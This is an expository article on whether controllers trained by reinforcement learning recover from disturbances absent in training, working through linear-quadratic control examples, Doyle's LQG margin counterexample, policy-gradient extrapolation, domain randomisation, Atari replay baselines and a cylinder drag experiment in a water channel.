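# Do controllers trained on reward alone recover from disturbances they never saw?

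## Feedback, replay and unseen disturbances

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts in a simulator or on a real machine and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the outcome. Training then adjusts the program to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, simulated bodies, walking robots and robot hands this way.

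Training a controller on reward alone does not guarantee that it can correct errors. Training may produce a rule that leads back to the task from many different situations, or something closer to a recording of one successful run. Both can earn the same reward as long as every run goes to plan. When faced with a disturbance that never occurred in training, such as a shove or a heavier load, some controllers recover and others fall at the first push. The training score often does not distinguish between them.

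### Policies, feedback and recovery

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a controller observes into its next action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy "trained on reward alone" had no demonstrations to copy, unlike in *imitation learning*, where a policy learns to reproduce recorded examples. People still shape the result because, as Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, the researcher has to design the reward and the starting states, which the world does not supply.

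*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between open-loop and feedback policies. An *open-loop* policy determines all its actions from the initial input. A *feedback* (or closed-loop) policy keeps choosing actions based on how the environment has changed, which matters when a small mistake can cause a big error in the next state.

One machine can combine feedback and open-loop replay, so it helps to specify which part is open-loop. In the acrobatic helicopter flights that Osa and colleagues describe, the planned path stayed fixed during the flight while a lower-level controller used feedback to follow it. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) drives walking robots with oscillators, which are in effect clocks, but a separate controller converts their target joint positions into motor torques.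 Many recent robot-arm policies issue a batch of actions at a time and carry out some of them before taking the next observation.

A *disturbance* is anything that moves the system off its expected course, such as a push, a sensor error or a moved object. A policy's *recovery region* is the set of states from which it can return to its task. For example, a walking robot's recovery region might include stumbling but not lying on its back. *State coverage* is the range of situations the policy visited during training. Much of the debate in this field is about how far a recovery region can extend beyond state coverage.

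### Why the reward may not decide

A fixed plan and a conditional one differ only if the same actions can lead to more than one state. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A fixed plan has to commit to a side in advance, whereas a conditional plan allows the controller to go in and take whichever passage is open. If every run starts in the same state and every action has exactly one result, observations provide no additional information.

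Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built learning algorithms for that setting. The algorithms search for a sequence of actions directly, without a policy, and the resulting sequences swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright without feedback. Eberhard et al. note that an open-loop controller cannot keep the pendulum balanced against disturbances, except by a trick called vibrational control.

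A system with a single number for its state makes the tie, and how it breaks, easy to see. Call the state x, and suppose the goal is to bring it to zero. It evolves as

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

where u is the action. With no action, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. The feedback law u = −0.7x turns the equation into x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the state halves each time. Starting from x = 1, the law produces the actions −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on. Record these and play them back from x = 1, and the recording passes through the same states with the same actions. No reward computed from states and actions can tell the two apart. If the reward at each step is minus the square of x, both total −1.33 over ten steps.

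Now add a disturbance of 0.1, so that the run starts from 1.1.

| Step | Either controller, undisturbed | Replay from 1.1 | Feedback from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.280 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.620 | 0.001 |

The error is the gap between the disturbed run and the undisturbed one. Under replay it grows by a factor of 1.2 each step, reaching 0.1 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 0.62, after ten steps. Under feedback it halves each step, falling to about 0.0001. The totals now differ too, at −3.06 for replay and −1.61 for feedback. A short test would miss the problem with replay, because the state keeps falling for four steps before it starts to rise.

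The error grew under replay because the factor of 1.2 is greater than 1. Had the system been x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), the error would have shrunk to about 0.01 in ten steps. Eberhard and colleagues make the general point that no reaction is necessary if disturbances are small and the system is stable. They tested fixed action sequences on two simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with a random starting state in each episode. Over 100 steps, the sequences performed about as well as policies from soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm whose policies do read the state. So a body's recovery from a small disturbance does not show that its controller reacted to it.

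A policy can read the state and still fail to recover. One example is a policy that looks up the nearest state in the recorded run and issues the action taken there. It is formally a feedback policy, and from x = 1 it earns exactly the same reward as the other two. From 1.1 it brings the state to within 0.002 of zero in ten steps, about as well as the proper law. But the recorded run contains no negative states. If a disturbance puts the state at −0.1, the nearest recorded state and its action are both almost zero, so the error grows just as it did under replay. The policy also fails from any state above 3.5, because the strongest recorded action, −0.7, is too weak to bring the state down. The states visited in the recorded run therefore determine the boundaries of the policy's recovery region.

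### How trial and error can produce correction

Training is rarely as free of disturbances as this example, even in a deterministic simulator. Learning algorithms explore by randomly varying the policy's actions to find which ones score better. Each variation pushes the state slightly off its usual path, and the reward that follows depends on what the policy does next.

Suppose exploration adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action in the scalar system. With the fixed recording, these errors accumulate and grow, and the state's standard deviation reaches about 0.92 by step ten. Under the feedback law it settles near 0.12. The average penalty at step ten, in squared units, is about 0.85 for the recording and 0.013 for the feedback law. The reward function is unchanged and still has no term for recovery, but the controller that corrects errors now receives a much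 lower penalty. Actions that lead back towards reward score better than actions that do not, so the training procedure reinforces them in the off-path states where they occurred.

Varied starting states work in the same way over longer distances, by placing the policy in situations that small action noise would rarely reach.

It is less clear how much correction exploration noise can teach on its own. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters with a reward for following reference motions, and they withstood sizeable pushes although training had included none. *DeepMimic* suggests that exploration noise was largely responsible, but only as a conjecture. Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained with random action noise, but their walkers, trained from a narrow range of starting states, fell after small perturbations and could not get up. These findings are compatible if noise teaches correction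 only in the region of states it reaches and the size of that region varies from task to task. Even in a linear system, training may never visit some directions of the state, and the controller then doesn't learn to correct errors along them.

### What counts as unseen

"Unseen" can refer to the kind of disturbance, its size or its timing. If a policy trained only on a floor with constant friction, a floor that becomes slippery is a new kind of disturbance. If training included pushes of up to 50 newtons, a push of 80 newtons is new in size. If objects moved only between runs in training, an object that moves halfway through a test run is new in timing.

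The timing of a disturbance can greatly change the result. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, applies similar changes before a run and during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the receptacle for the object had moved beforehand and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change came beforehand and in 60.8% when it came during the run, presumably because the late change left part of the task undisturbed. Success against a change made before a run is therefore weak evidence of success against one made during it, and vice versa. The policies in the benchmark mostly learned by imitation, so these figures don't show how controllers trained on reward would perform.

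A test push within the range used in training is not an unseen disturbance, even if that exact push never occurred. Suppose the simulator shoves a robot at random moments with a random force of up to 50 newtons. A test push of 37.2 newtons at step 412 is almost certainly new, but training has already rewarded the policy for handling very similar pushes. If such small differences counted, every test of every policy would be a test on unseen conditions. In *domain randomisation*, designers deliberately vary masses, friction, delays, pushes and other conditions in simulation so that the policy must cope with all of them. This can be a very good way to make a robot robust, but recovery within the randomised range is evidence that practice works, not that a policy can recover from disturbances it never practised.

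Whether two disturbances count as different kinds is partly a matter of judgement. A push at the hip and a burst of exploration noise at the joints have different causes, but both may leave the body leaning forward and moving slightly too fast. A policy whose only input is the state of the body has no information about which one occurred. A disturbance that the experimenter counts as new can therefore produce states that the policy has visited many times, so a fair interpretation of any recovery has to consider both whether the disturbance was new and whether the states were.

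### Perturbing, replaying and freezing

The most direct test is to disturb the system and see whether the policy returns to its task. The disturbance can be physical, as in *DeepMimic*, which raised the force of a push by 10 newtons at a time until the character fell, or internal, as in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which includes trials that erase the policy's memory partway through. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts a robot arm in an already disturbed state and allows it up to 520 control steps to finish the job. These tests map part of the recovery region. They don't show what produced the recovery, since a stable body may come back unaided, or whether the policy would recover from disturbances that nobody tried. An *adversary*, meaning a search procedure or second policy that looks for the disturbances most likely to cause failure, can find some of those untried disturbances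 but not all of them.

A *replay test* checks whether a policy's performance depends on feedback by recording its actions during a run and playing them back without observations. Eberhard and colleagues replayed the actions of their soft actor-critic policies in a new episode, where any loss of reward came only from the random starting state. If the replay does as well as the live policy, feedback was unnecessary under those conditions, but the policy may still use its observations and be able to correct errors. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, report replays that nearly matched the live policy on a physical system. They state that they have not yet tested how the live policy rejects disturbances.

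Replay is more informative when combined with a disturbance, as in the scalar example. After a disturbance, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replays actions from an undisturbed reference run instead of letting the policy continue. This lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 percentage points across five policies, so the policies' own actions after the disturbance worked better on average than the recorded ones.

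In a *frozen-observation test*, the policy keeps running but receives an old observation after the disturbance. A drop in performance can show that the policy was using the new information, but freezing is itself a disturbance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* freezes the camera images just before the disturbance and holds them for about an eighth of a normal run. Freezing the images in an otherwise normal run cut one policy's success rate, that of OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1% to 45.6%. The benchmark therefore subtracts the drop that freezing causes in a normal run from the drop it causes under disturbance. When the target object moved during the run, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, which gives (5.4 − 0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = −46.1 points. The negative score means that live images helped less than they do in a normal run, not that they were useless. Freezing could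 lower a 5.4% success rate by at most 5.4 points, so the score mostly reflects how badly the policy was already doing with live images when the object moved.

Fresh observations can even make a policy perform worse. With an obstacle in the arm's path, π0.5, another policy in the benchmark, succeeded in 21.1% of runs with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones. When the camera moved, it succeeded in 16.3% of runs with live images and 38.8% with frozen ones. The policy was evidently responding to the live images, and its responses lowered its success rate.

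## Linear systems, where the answer can be calculated

The scalar system in the previous section belongs to a class of problems for which engineers can calculate the best controller with algebra. These problems are useful for checking training because the calculated controller is the best possible under the reward, so any difference between it and a trained policy comes from the training.

### The linear quadratic regulator

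In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

The state x may now be a list of several numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The matrix A describes how the state changes when left alone, B describes the effect of the actions u, and w is random noise. Each step costs

xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where Q penalises states away from zero and R penalises effort. The reward is minus the cost.

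The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the policy with the lowest total cost, or the lowest average cost per step if the noise never stops. Provided that some policy can stabilise the system, it has the form u = −Kx, with

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The matrix P solves an equation known as the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

P has a concrete meaning. Without noise, xᵀPx is the lowest possible cost of everything that happens from state x onwards.

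The law u = −0.7x from the scalar example is the LQR for a cost of 0.56x² + u² per step, with P = 1.4. To check this, suppose that the best achievable cost from the next state onwards is 1.4 times the square of that state. The controller at x should then choose the u that minimises

0.56x² + u² + 1.4(1.2x + u)².

The minimum is at u = −0.7x, and the total there is 1.4x², which is what we supposed.

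The calculation doesn't depend on how the system reached x, so a shove, a gust and an unlucky start call for the same action if they leave the system in the same state. The cost function doesn't need a term for each disturbance because it penalizes any deviation from zero, whatever the cause, and the controller minimizes the total penalty by returning to zero. The calculation also holds for every x, so the recovery region of the optimal law is the whole state space. Noise doesn't change the gain and only adds an unavoidable cost per step, which in the scalar example is 1.4 times the variance of the noise.

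However, the same push of size d at every step holds the scalar system at 2d, because the law has no way to detect that the push is permanent. The claim about "the whole state space" also assumes actions of unlimited strength, which no real motor provides.

### Changes to the system itself

A shove changes the state but not A or B. A worn motor or a heavier load changes the system itself, so the optimal law for the old system may not suit the new one. Control engineers measure tolerance of such changes with *margins*. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the effect of every action can be multiplied without making the system unstable. The phase margin is the amount of lag the feedback loop can have before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is a full cycle of oscillation.

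Continuous-time LQR has a classical robustness guarantee. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, gives it as an infinite upward gain margin, a tolerated gain reduction of at least 50%, and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees in each input channel. So a motor may have half its expected strength, or a thousand times as much as expected, and the system still returns to zero. Alternatively, corrections may arrive a sixth of a cycle late. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, add the condition that the cost contains no term multiplying state by action.

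The guarantee holds because the optimal controller's feedback does not amplify a disturbance that enters at the input, whatever its frequency. A loop on the edge of instability amplifies disturbances at some frequency without limit, so the optimal loop must be some distance from that edge. It stays stable if its gain changes by a factor of two or its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

In discrete time the guarantee is weaker, since the controller cannot react between samples. Postlethwaite notes that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as sampling gets faster. In the scalar example, if the effect of each action changes by a factor m, the state is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.7m at each step. The system is stable for m between about 0.29 and 3.14. Above that range, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. The guarantee that the system stays stable when the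 effect of each action is halved can also fail. If the penalty on effort is so heavy that the penalty on the state hardly matters, the optimal gain falls to about 0.367, and with half that gain the state grows by 1.7% per step.

Still, the optimal controller tolerates large changes in motor strength, even though the cost function it minimizes is defined for a system with only one motor strength. A policy trained on reward alone that reached this optimum would handle a kind of disturbance absent from its training.

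The guarantee covers errors in the modeled effect of the actions, but not every error in the model. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, describe a scalar system whose state grows by 5% a step without control, with a penalty on effort 1,000 times that on the state. A designer who believes the growth is only 1% calculates a gain of 0.0424. With that gain, the real state is multiplied by 1.05 − 0.0424, or about 1.008, at each step, so errors keep growing.

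### Directions that training never visits

*Policy gradient* methods start from some gain K and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers the cost. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that such a method converges to the optimal gain for a single linear system. Such proofs typically assume that the starting states used in training span the whole state space. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies training on starting states that don't.

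A two-dimensional version of the scalar example shows the difficulty. Let A = 1.2I and B = I, where I is the identity matrix, so that each coordinate grows by 20% a step and has its own actuator. The penalties for each coordinate are the same as before, K starts at zero, and every training run begins at (1, 0) with no noise. The second coordinate therefore stays at zero. The gain on it multiplies zero at every step, so changing that gain affects neither the actions nor the cost. Its gradient is zero, and training never changes it. The gain from the first coordinate to the second actuator also stays at zero, because any other value would only add cost.

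| Policy | Gain on first coordinate | Gain on second coordinate | Cost from (1, 0) | Second coordinate, ten steps after an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| Calculated optimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.0001 |

The figures assume long training runs. The trained policy uses feedback and corrects errors of any size in the first coordinate. An error in the second coordinate grows by 20% a step, just as it would if recorded actions were replayed, and more training from (1, 0) would not help, however long it ran.

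Razin et al. prove the general result that, when there is no penalty on effort and K starts at zero, the learned controller takes zero action in any state perpendicular to all the states visited in training. They give A = B = I as an example of a system where this rules out any extrapolation, whichever initial states training uses.

The outcome is different if the system itself moves the state into new directions. Suppose A swaps the two coordinates at each step, without growth. While K is still zero, a run from (1, 0) goes to (0, 1) and back, so both gains receive a gradient. This is the two-dimensional form of a construction by Razin and colleagues. One gradient step of the right size minimises the training cost and, with runs of ten steps, also gives the second coordinate 10/12 of its ideal gain. An error of 0.1 in that coordinate shrinks to about 0.017 in one step and disappears in the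 next. The swap is an easy test, though, because even a controller with no gain on the second coordinate would remove the same error in two steps, since the swap moves it into the first coordinate, where the gain is right.

Razin and colleagues prove that when A is random rather than designed to explore, even a single gradient step gives some extrapolation on average. The guaranteed amount is minute because the proof permits only a tiny step. With five dimensions and five-step runs, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is less than two parts in a hundred billion. In their experiments at that size, over 20 runs, they found no extrapolation with A = I and substantial but imperfect extrapolation with both the shifting system and random ones.

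They saw something similar with neural-network policies on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. Both fall when uncontrolled, so early training runs pass through positions below the starting ones. The trained policies reached the target almost perfectly from starting positions lower than any used in training. Minimizing the training cost did not guarantee this result, since the researchers could also construct policies that did well from the training starts and badly from the others.

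All of this theory assumes exact gradients and no exploration noise. In the two-dimensional example, random variation in the actions would push the second coordinate off zero, and training would begin to adjust its gain. In a linear system, such noise eventually reaches every direction that the actions can influence. But the gradient it produces is proportional to the square of the deviation, so learning is slow at first when the noise is small. State coverage therefore depends on the system's own motion, the exploration noise, and the choice of starting states.

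### When the controller cannot see the whole state

An LQR reads the full state without error. Real machines have a few noisy sensors, and the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problem takes this into account. The controller receives only y = Cx + v, where C describes what the sensors measure and v is sensor noise. The optimal policy then has two parts. An estimator called a Kalman filter runs a model of the system and corrects its estimate x̂ with each measurement:

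x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t)).

The policy applies the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −Kx̂. The gain and the estimator are each optimal for their own task, but the combination has no guaranteed margins, unlike the LQR alone. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows this with a counterexample.

Doyle's system has two state variables, one sensor and one motor, and it is unstable when left alone. Write q for the penalty on the state, relative to a penalty of 1 on effort, and σ for the strength of the noise that disturbs the state, relative to sensor noise of strength 1. The optimal control gain on each variable is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the motor's real effect be m times what the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

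m < 1 + 1/(df).

The motor may be at most 5.6% stronger than expected when q = σ = 1, and at most 0.09% stronger when q = σ = 1,000. Increasing q and σ further makes this margin arbitrarily small.

The problem comes from the filter's model, which assumes m is exactly 1 when it predicts the effect of each action. If the motor is slightly stronger, the prediction is wrong by an amount proportional to the action. A large f makes the actions large, and a large d makes the estimate react strongly to the error. Full state feedback avoids this problem because it doesn't use a prediction. *doyle counterexample*, a set of notes on the same system, compares the two controllers for q = σ = 1. State feedback tolerates any motor strength above 0.471 times the expected value and has a phase margin of 61.8 degrees. The LQG controller tolerates only 0.92 to 1.06 times the expected value and has a phase margin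 of 9 degrees.

This policy responds to every measurement instead of replaying a fixed sequence of actions, and no other policy does better on average against the random shoves included in its cost function. Yet it can fail if a motor is a tenth of a percent too strong. Even in the linear case, then, recovery from disturbances to the state is poor evidence of tolerance to changes in the system. Systems that are stable on their own can have the same problem, and Doyle notes that examples with equally small margins are easy to construct.

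### Policy search inherits the problem

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a controller found by searching for high reward would be more robust than Doyle's, which came from equations. They converted Doyle's system to discrete time, with ten steps per second and q = σ = 1,000, and used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. The policy had a small internal memory, four adjustable numbers and no built-in model of the system. The search started from 30,000 random settings of those numbers, took 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the best result.

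| Controller | Average cost | Tolerated motor strength | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Best policy from search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The policy found by search performs about 8% worse than the optimal one and is a little more robust, but a motor 1.1% too strong still destabilises it. Better training would presumably make it less robust by bringing it closer to the optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the fragility comes from the reward rather than from too little data.

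Venkataraman and Seiler's other example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a fast, lightly damped vibration. They measure robustness by the *disk margin*, a number m such that the system stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor between 1/m and m, or when gain and phase change together within a matching range. The LQG optimum has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. They also searched 25 times for a simpler type of policy that could not reproduce the optimum exactly. The resulting policies earned similar rewards, with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. For the least robust of these policies, the disk margin guarantees stability only under changes in motor strength of up to about 1.3%, and for the most robust, under changes of over 20%.

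On Doyle's system, training the policy with stronger random shoves shrinks its margin. Stronger shoves mean a larger σ, which raises d and lowers 1/(df) in the formula for the margin. When the shoves are stronger, the best policy relies more on its sensors, which makes it more sensitive to errors in its predictions. A heavier penalty on the state also shrinks the margin, by raising f.

Venkataraman and Seiler address the failure by varying its cause during training. They multiply the policy's actions by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b that they resample each time they collect data. They tried values of b up to 0.4. In both examples, a larger b gave larger disk margins on average, and so more robustness, but worse performance on the original task.

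This is domain randomisation applied to one quantity, motor strength. After training with b = 0.2, a motor 10% too strong is no longer an unseen disturbance. The improvement in the disk margin extends somewhat beyond the variations used in training, because that measure includes phase changes that the training did not introduce directly. But the evidence comes from two small simulated systems, and Venkataraman and Seiler leave the theory behind the improvement to future work. The method also required knowing that motor strength was the weak point and, for the flexible aircraft, some trial and error to choose the region of policies to search.

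### Training on many linear systems at once

Researchers have begun to develop theory for the broader version of this remedy, in which A and B themselves vary. The objective is the average LQR cost over a collection of systems, all controlled by the same K. An unstable system has infinite cost in the long run, so if K fails to stabilise even one system in a finite collection, the average is infinite too. In the scalar example with 5% growth, including the true system in the collection would rule out the gain of 0.0424.

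Fujinami and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two other approaches for a system that the designer knows only from experimental data. *Certainty equivalence* treats the best estimate of the system as exact, and *robust control* designs for the worst system consistent with the data. With plenty of data, domain randomisation over a suitable range provably improves with more data at the best possible rate, as certainty equivalence does. This guarantee assumes that the real system is linear and, with high probability, lies inside the randomised range. With little data, both domain randomisation and robust control stabilised a simulated three-variable system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. They could not prove this advantage for domain randomisation, because a controller that performs well on average across the range might still perform very badly near the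 true system.

In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that policy gradient can find the best shared gain if the systems are sufficiently alike. Their condition is extremely strict. For a scalar system with a growth factor of 1.2 and equal penalties on state and effort, it allows the factor to vary by about five parts in a hundred million. Their experiments suggest that the true requirement is far looser. They varied the mass and length of a pendulum by up to 25% in each direction, and the method still converged. They found no case where differences between systems prevented convergence, except where no single gain could stabilise them all.

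Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from that last condition, assuming that some gain stabilises every sampled system and that training begins from such a gain. Each update computes an improved gain for the whole collection and moves only part of the way towards it. They prove that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable and, if the average cost is smooth, lowers that cost. Reaching the best gain requires a further assumption about the shape of the cost. They tested the method on 50 pendulums with the same 25% variation. The stability guarantee covers those 50 pendulums and does not extend to one outside the range. All three works also assume that the controller reads the full state, so their guarantees do not apply to Doyle's example.

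## Atari games and drag control, where replayed actions can match the policy

Engineers can calculate the best policy for a linear system, but nobody can do this for playing a video game or controlling a turbulent stream of water. Researchers can still test whether these tasks need feedback by comparing trained policies with fixed lists of actions. They have done this with Atari games and with a spinning cylinder in a real water channel. In both cases, a fixed list could do about as well as a trained policy, and sometimes better.

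### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment tests learning algorithms on dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The algorithm receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and collects points as its reward. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the original version was deterministic. Each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produced the same result.

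The Brute is an algorithm that exploits this. It keeps a tree of every game it has played, in which each branch is a sequence of actions together with the observations and points that followed. It builds a good sequence as follows:

1. It plays a first game at random and stores it as a branch.
2. It works backwards from the end of the game, giving each action a value equal to the points it earned plus the value of the best known action after it. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
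3. In the next game it follows the highest-valued actions from the start, with an occasional random action.
4. A random action usually leads to a part of the tree that doesn't exist yet, where all actions are tied at minus infinity, so the Brute plays at random from there to the end. It then stores the new branch and updates the values.

Suppose the best game so far scored 200 points, 120 of them before the 300th action. If the Brute tries a random 300th action and then earns 90 more points instead of 80, the new total is 210, and it follows the new branch from then on. It needs to try each sequence only once, because repeating a sequence gives the same result. The Brute also explores less at points it has visited often, which concentrates the search on extending a few promising games.

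The Brute uses observations only to label points in the tree and cannot identify a ship or an enemy in them. In a deterministic game, the actions alone determine which point comes next. The Brute in effect keeps the sequence of actions from its best game and changes parts of it.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two ordinary learning algorithms on five games, after 50 million frames of play each. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how many points each action will lead to. The other algorithm, a version of Sarsa, makes similar estimates from hand-designed image features. The Brute scored about twice as much as either in Space Invaders and easily won in Asterix. It lost in Beam Rider and Seaquest, and in Freeway it scored about 1 point while the other two scored about 32. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used a different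 evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

A high score in the original environment was therefore poor evidence that an algorithm had learned to react to the game.

### Sticky actions

Machado et al. proposed a small change to the environment called *sticky actions*. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the last action it executed instead of the one the player has just chosen. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds. The algorithms in these experiments hold each choice for five frames, so only about one choice in a thousand never takes effect.

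These delays are tiny, but a recording can't correct for them. A sequence that changes action 50 times has a 0.75⁵⁰ chance, less than one in a million, of playing out exactly as recorded. Once a ship is a few pixels from its recorded position, a shot can miss, and the later actions no longer fit the situation.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, original | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
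|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game. Sarsa lost at most 19% and DQN at most 11%, and DQN's scores rose slightly in two games.

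All three algorithms trained with sticky actions before receiving their "sticky" scores. The table therefore shows that DQN and Sarsa can learn in a slightly random game and that the Brute can't. It doesn't show whether a DQN policy trained in the original game would recover from sticky actions it had never seen.

The Brute fails even though it formally uses feedback. If a delayed action changes the screen, the Brute moves to a different point in its tree, but that point is usually new and has no recorded values, so the Brute plays at random. It needs an exact match with the entire history of the game, whereas the lookup policy in the scalar example used the nearest recorded state. DQN and Sarsa can treat a screen with the ship slightly to the left much like the screens they were trained on.

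Hausknecht and Stone ran a test closer to the missing one in 2015, and Machado and colleagues reproduce the results. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to play the games, and compared networks trained in deterministic games with others trained with some randomness. Across 61 games, the networks from deterministic training did much worse when mild randomness, including repeated actions, was added. The networks trained with randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the random ones. At least for this type of algorithm, training for score in an undisturbed game produced policies that could perform much worse under small disturbances they had never seen.

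The effect of sticky actions on ordinary learning algorithms also varies more than the five games suggest. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions the default in *Dopamine*, a software package for this kind of research, and found that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and of a stronger successor called Rainbow. With sticky actions on, Rainbow still scored higher than DQN, and its score in Space Invaders seemed to improve.

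### Go-Explore: find a recording, then train a policy

The Brute's weakness is that it produces a recorded sequence of actions but doesn't train a policy from it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a family of algorithms whose main version does train a policy from recordings.

Go-Explore's first stage uses no policy. It groups similar-looking screens into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, each with the best action sequence found so far for getting there. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores the saved game state and takes random actions for up to 100 steps. If these lead to a new cell, or to a known cell by a better route, it updates the archive. Restoring a saved state requires a simulator, and the action sequences this stage finds are as brittle as the Brute's.

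The first stage found action sequences that beat average human scores in all 55 games the researchers tried. With enough search, then, a controller could beat those scores without feedback, as long as nothing disturbed the game.

The second stage trains a neural network by trial and error with sticky actions switched on. The network starts near the end of a stored sequence, where the remaining points are close, and starts progressively earlier as it succeeds. Sticky actions keep pushing the game slightly off the stored path, so the network also practises scoring from nearby situations. Part of the training imitates the stored sequences as demonstrations, but they came from the first stage's search for points, not from a person.

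Ecoffet and colleagues ran this compute-heavy second stage on 11 difficult games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, the stored sequences averaged 24,758 points and the trained policies averaged 43,791 with sticky actions on. The policies scored higher than the sequences in seven games, scored lower in three, and tied in Freeway. In Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 for the sequences to 7,588 for the policies. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because each policy could learn from the best of ten first-stage runs and the second-stage training was also better at refining the score.

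Go-Explore is good evidence that a brittle recording of actions can be turned into a policy that tolerates randomness. The policies learned this tolerance by training with the same randomness used in the test, so sticky actions were not an unseen disturbance for them either. Ecoffet and colleagues also note that some recorded sequences may depend on luck that no policy could reliably reproduce in a random environment, though this was not a major obstacle in their experiments. Another version of Go-Explore avoids this problem by training a policy from the start to return to promising cells, so it can explore with randomness present.

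### A cylinder in a water channel

The replays by Terpin and D'Andrea are more surprising than those in Atari because flowing water, unlike an Atari game, cannot repeat itself exactly. Their experiment used a water channel that fits inside a 90-litre aquarium. Water flows at 12 centimetres per second past a cylinder 4.2 centimetres wide, leaving a chaotic, swirling wake. A motor can spin the cylinder in either direction at up to two and a half turns per second, and a sensor measures the drag, the force of the water pushing the cylinder downstream. A laser lights up tiny glass beads in the water, and a camera tracks them to estimate the flow behind the cylinder.

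The policy set the cylinder's speed 30 times a second. It observed the drag, its own last command, the actual motor speed and the estimated flow. The learning algorithm, DreamerV3, trained the policy directly on the water, without a simulator. The reward was the increase in drag since the start of the episode in one task, and the decrease in the other. A full training run had 60 episodes, each lasting 60 seconds after a 60-second wait for the water to settle.

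Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the policy's commands during training and played each recording back five times, without giving the controller any observations. They let the water settle before each replay too, so the starting conditions were similar but not identical. The table shows the average change in drag compared with a stationary cylinder. The results for the policy and its replays come from near the end of training. The last row shows the result of rotating the cylinder back and forth at a fixed frequency. They chose this rotation after testing 129 settings.

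| Control | Task: increase drag | Task: reduce drag |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Replayed commands | +23.2% | −32.1% |
| Fixed rhythm | +26.6% | −29.7% |

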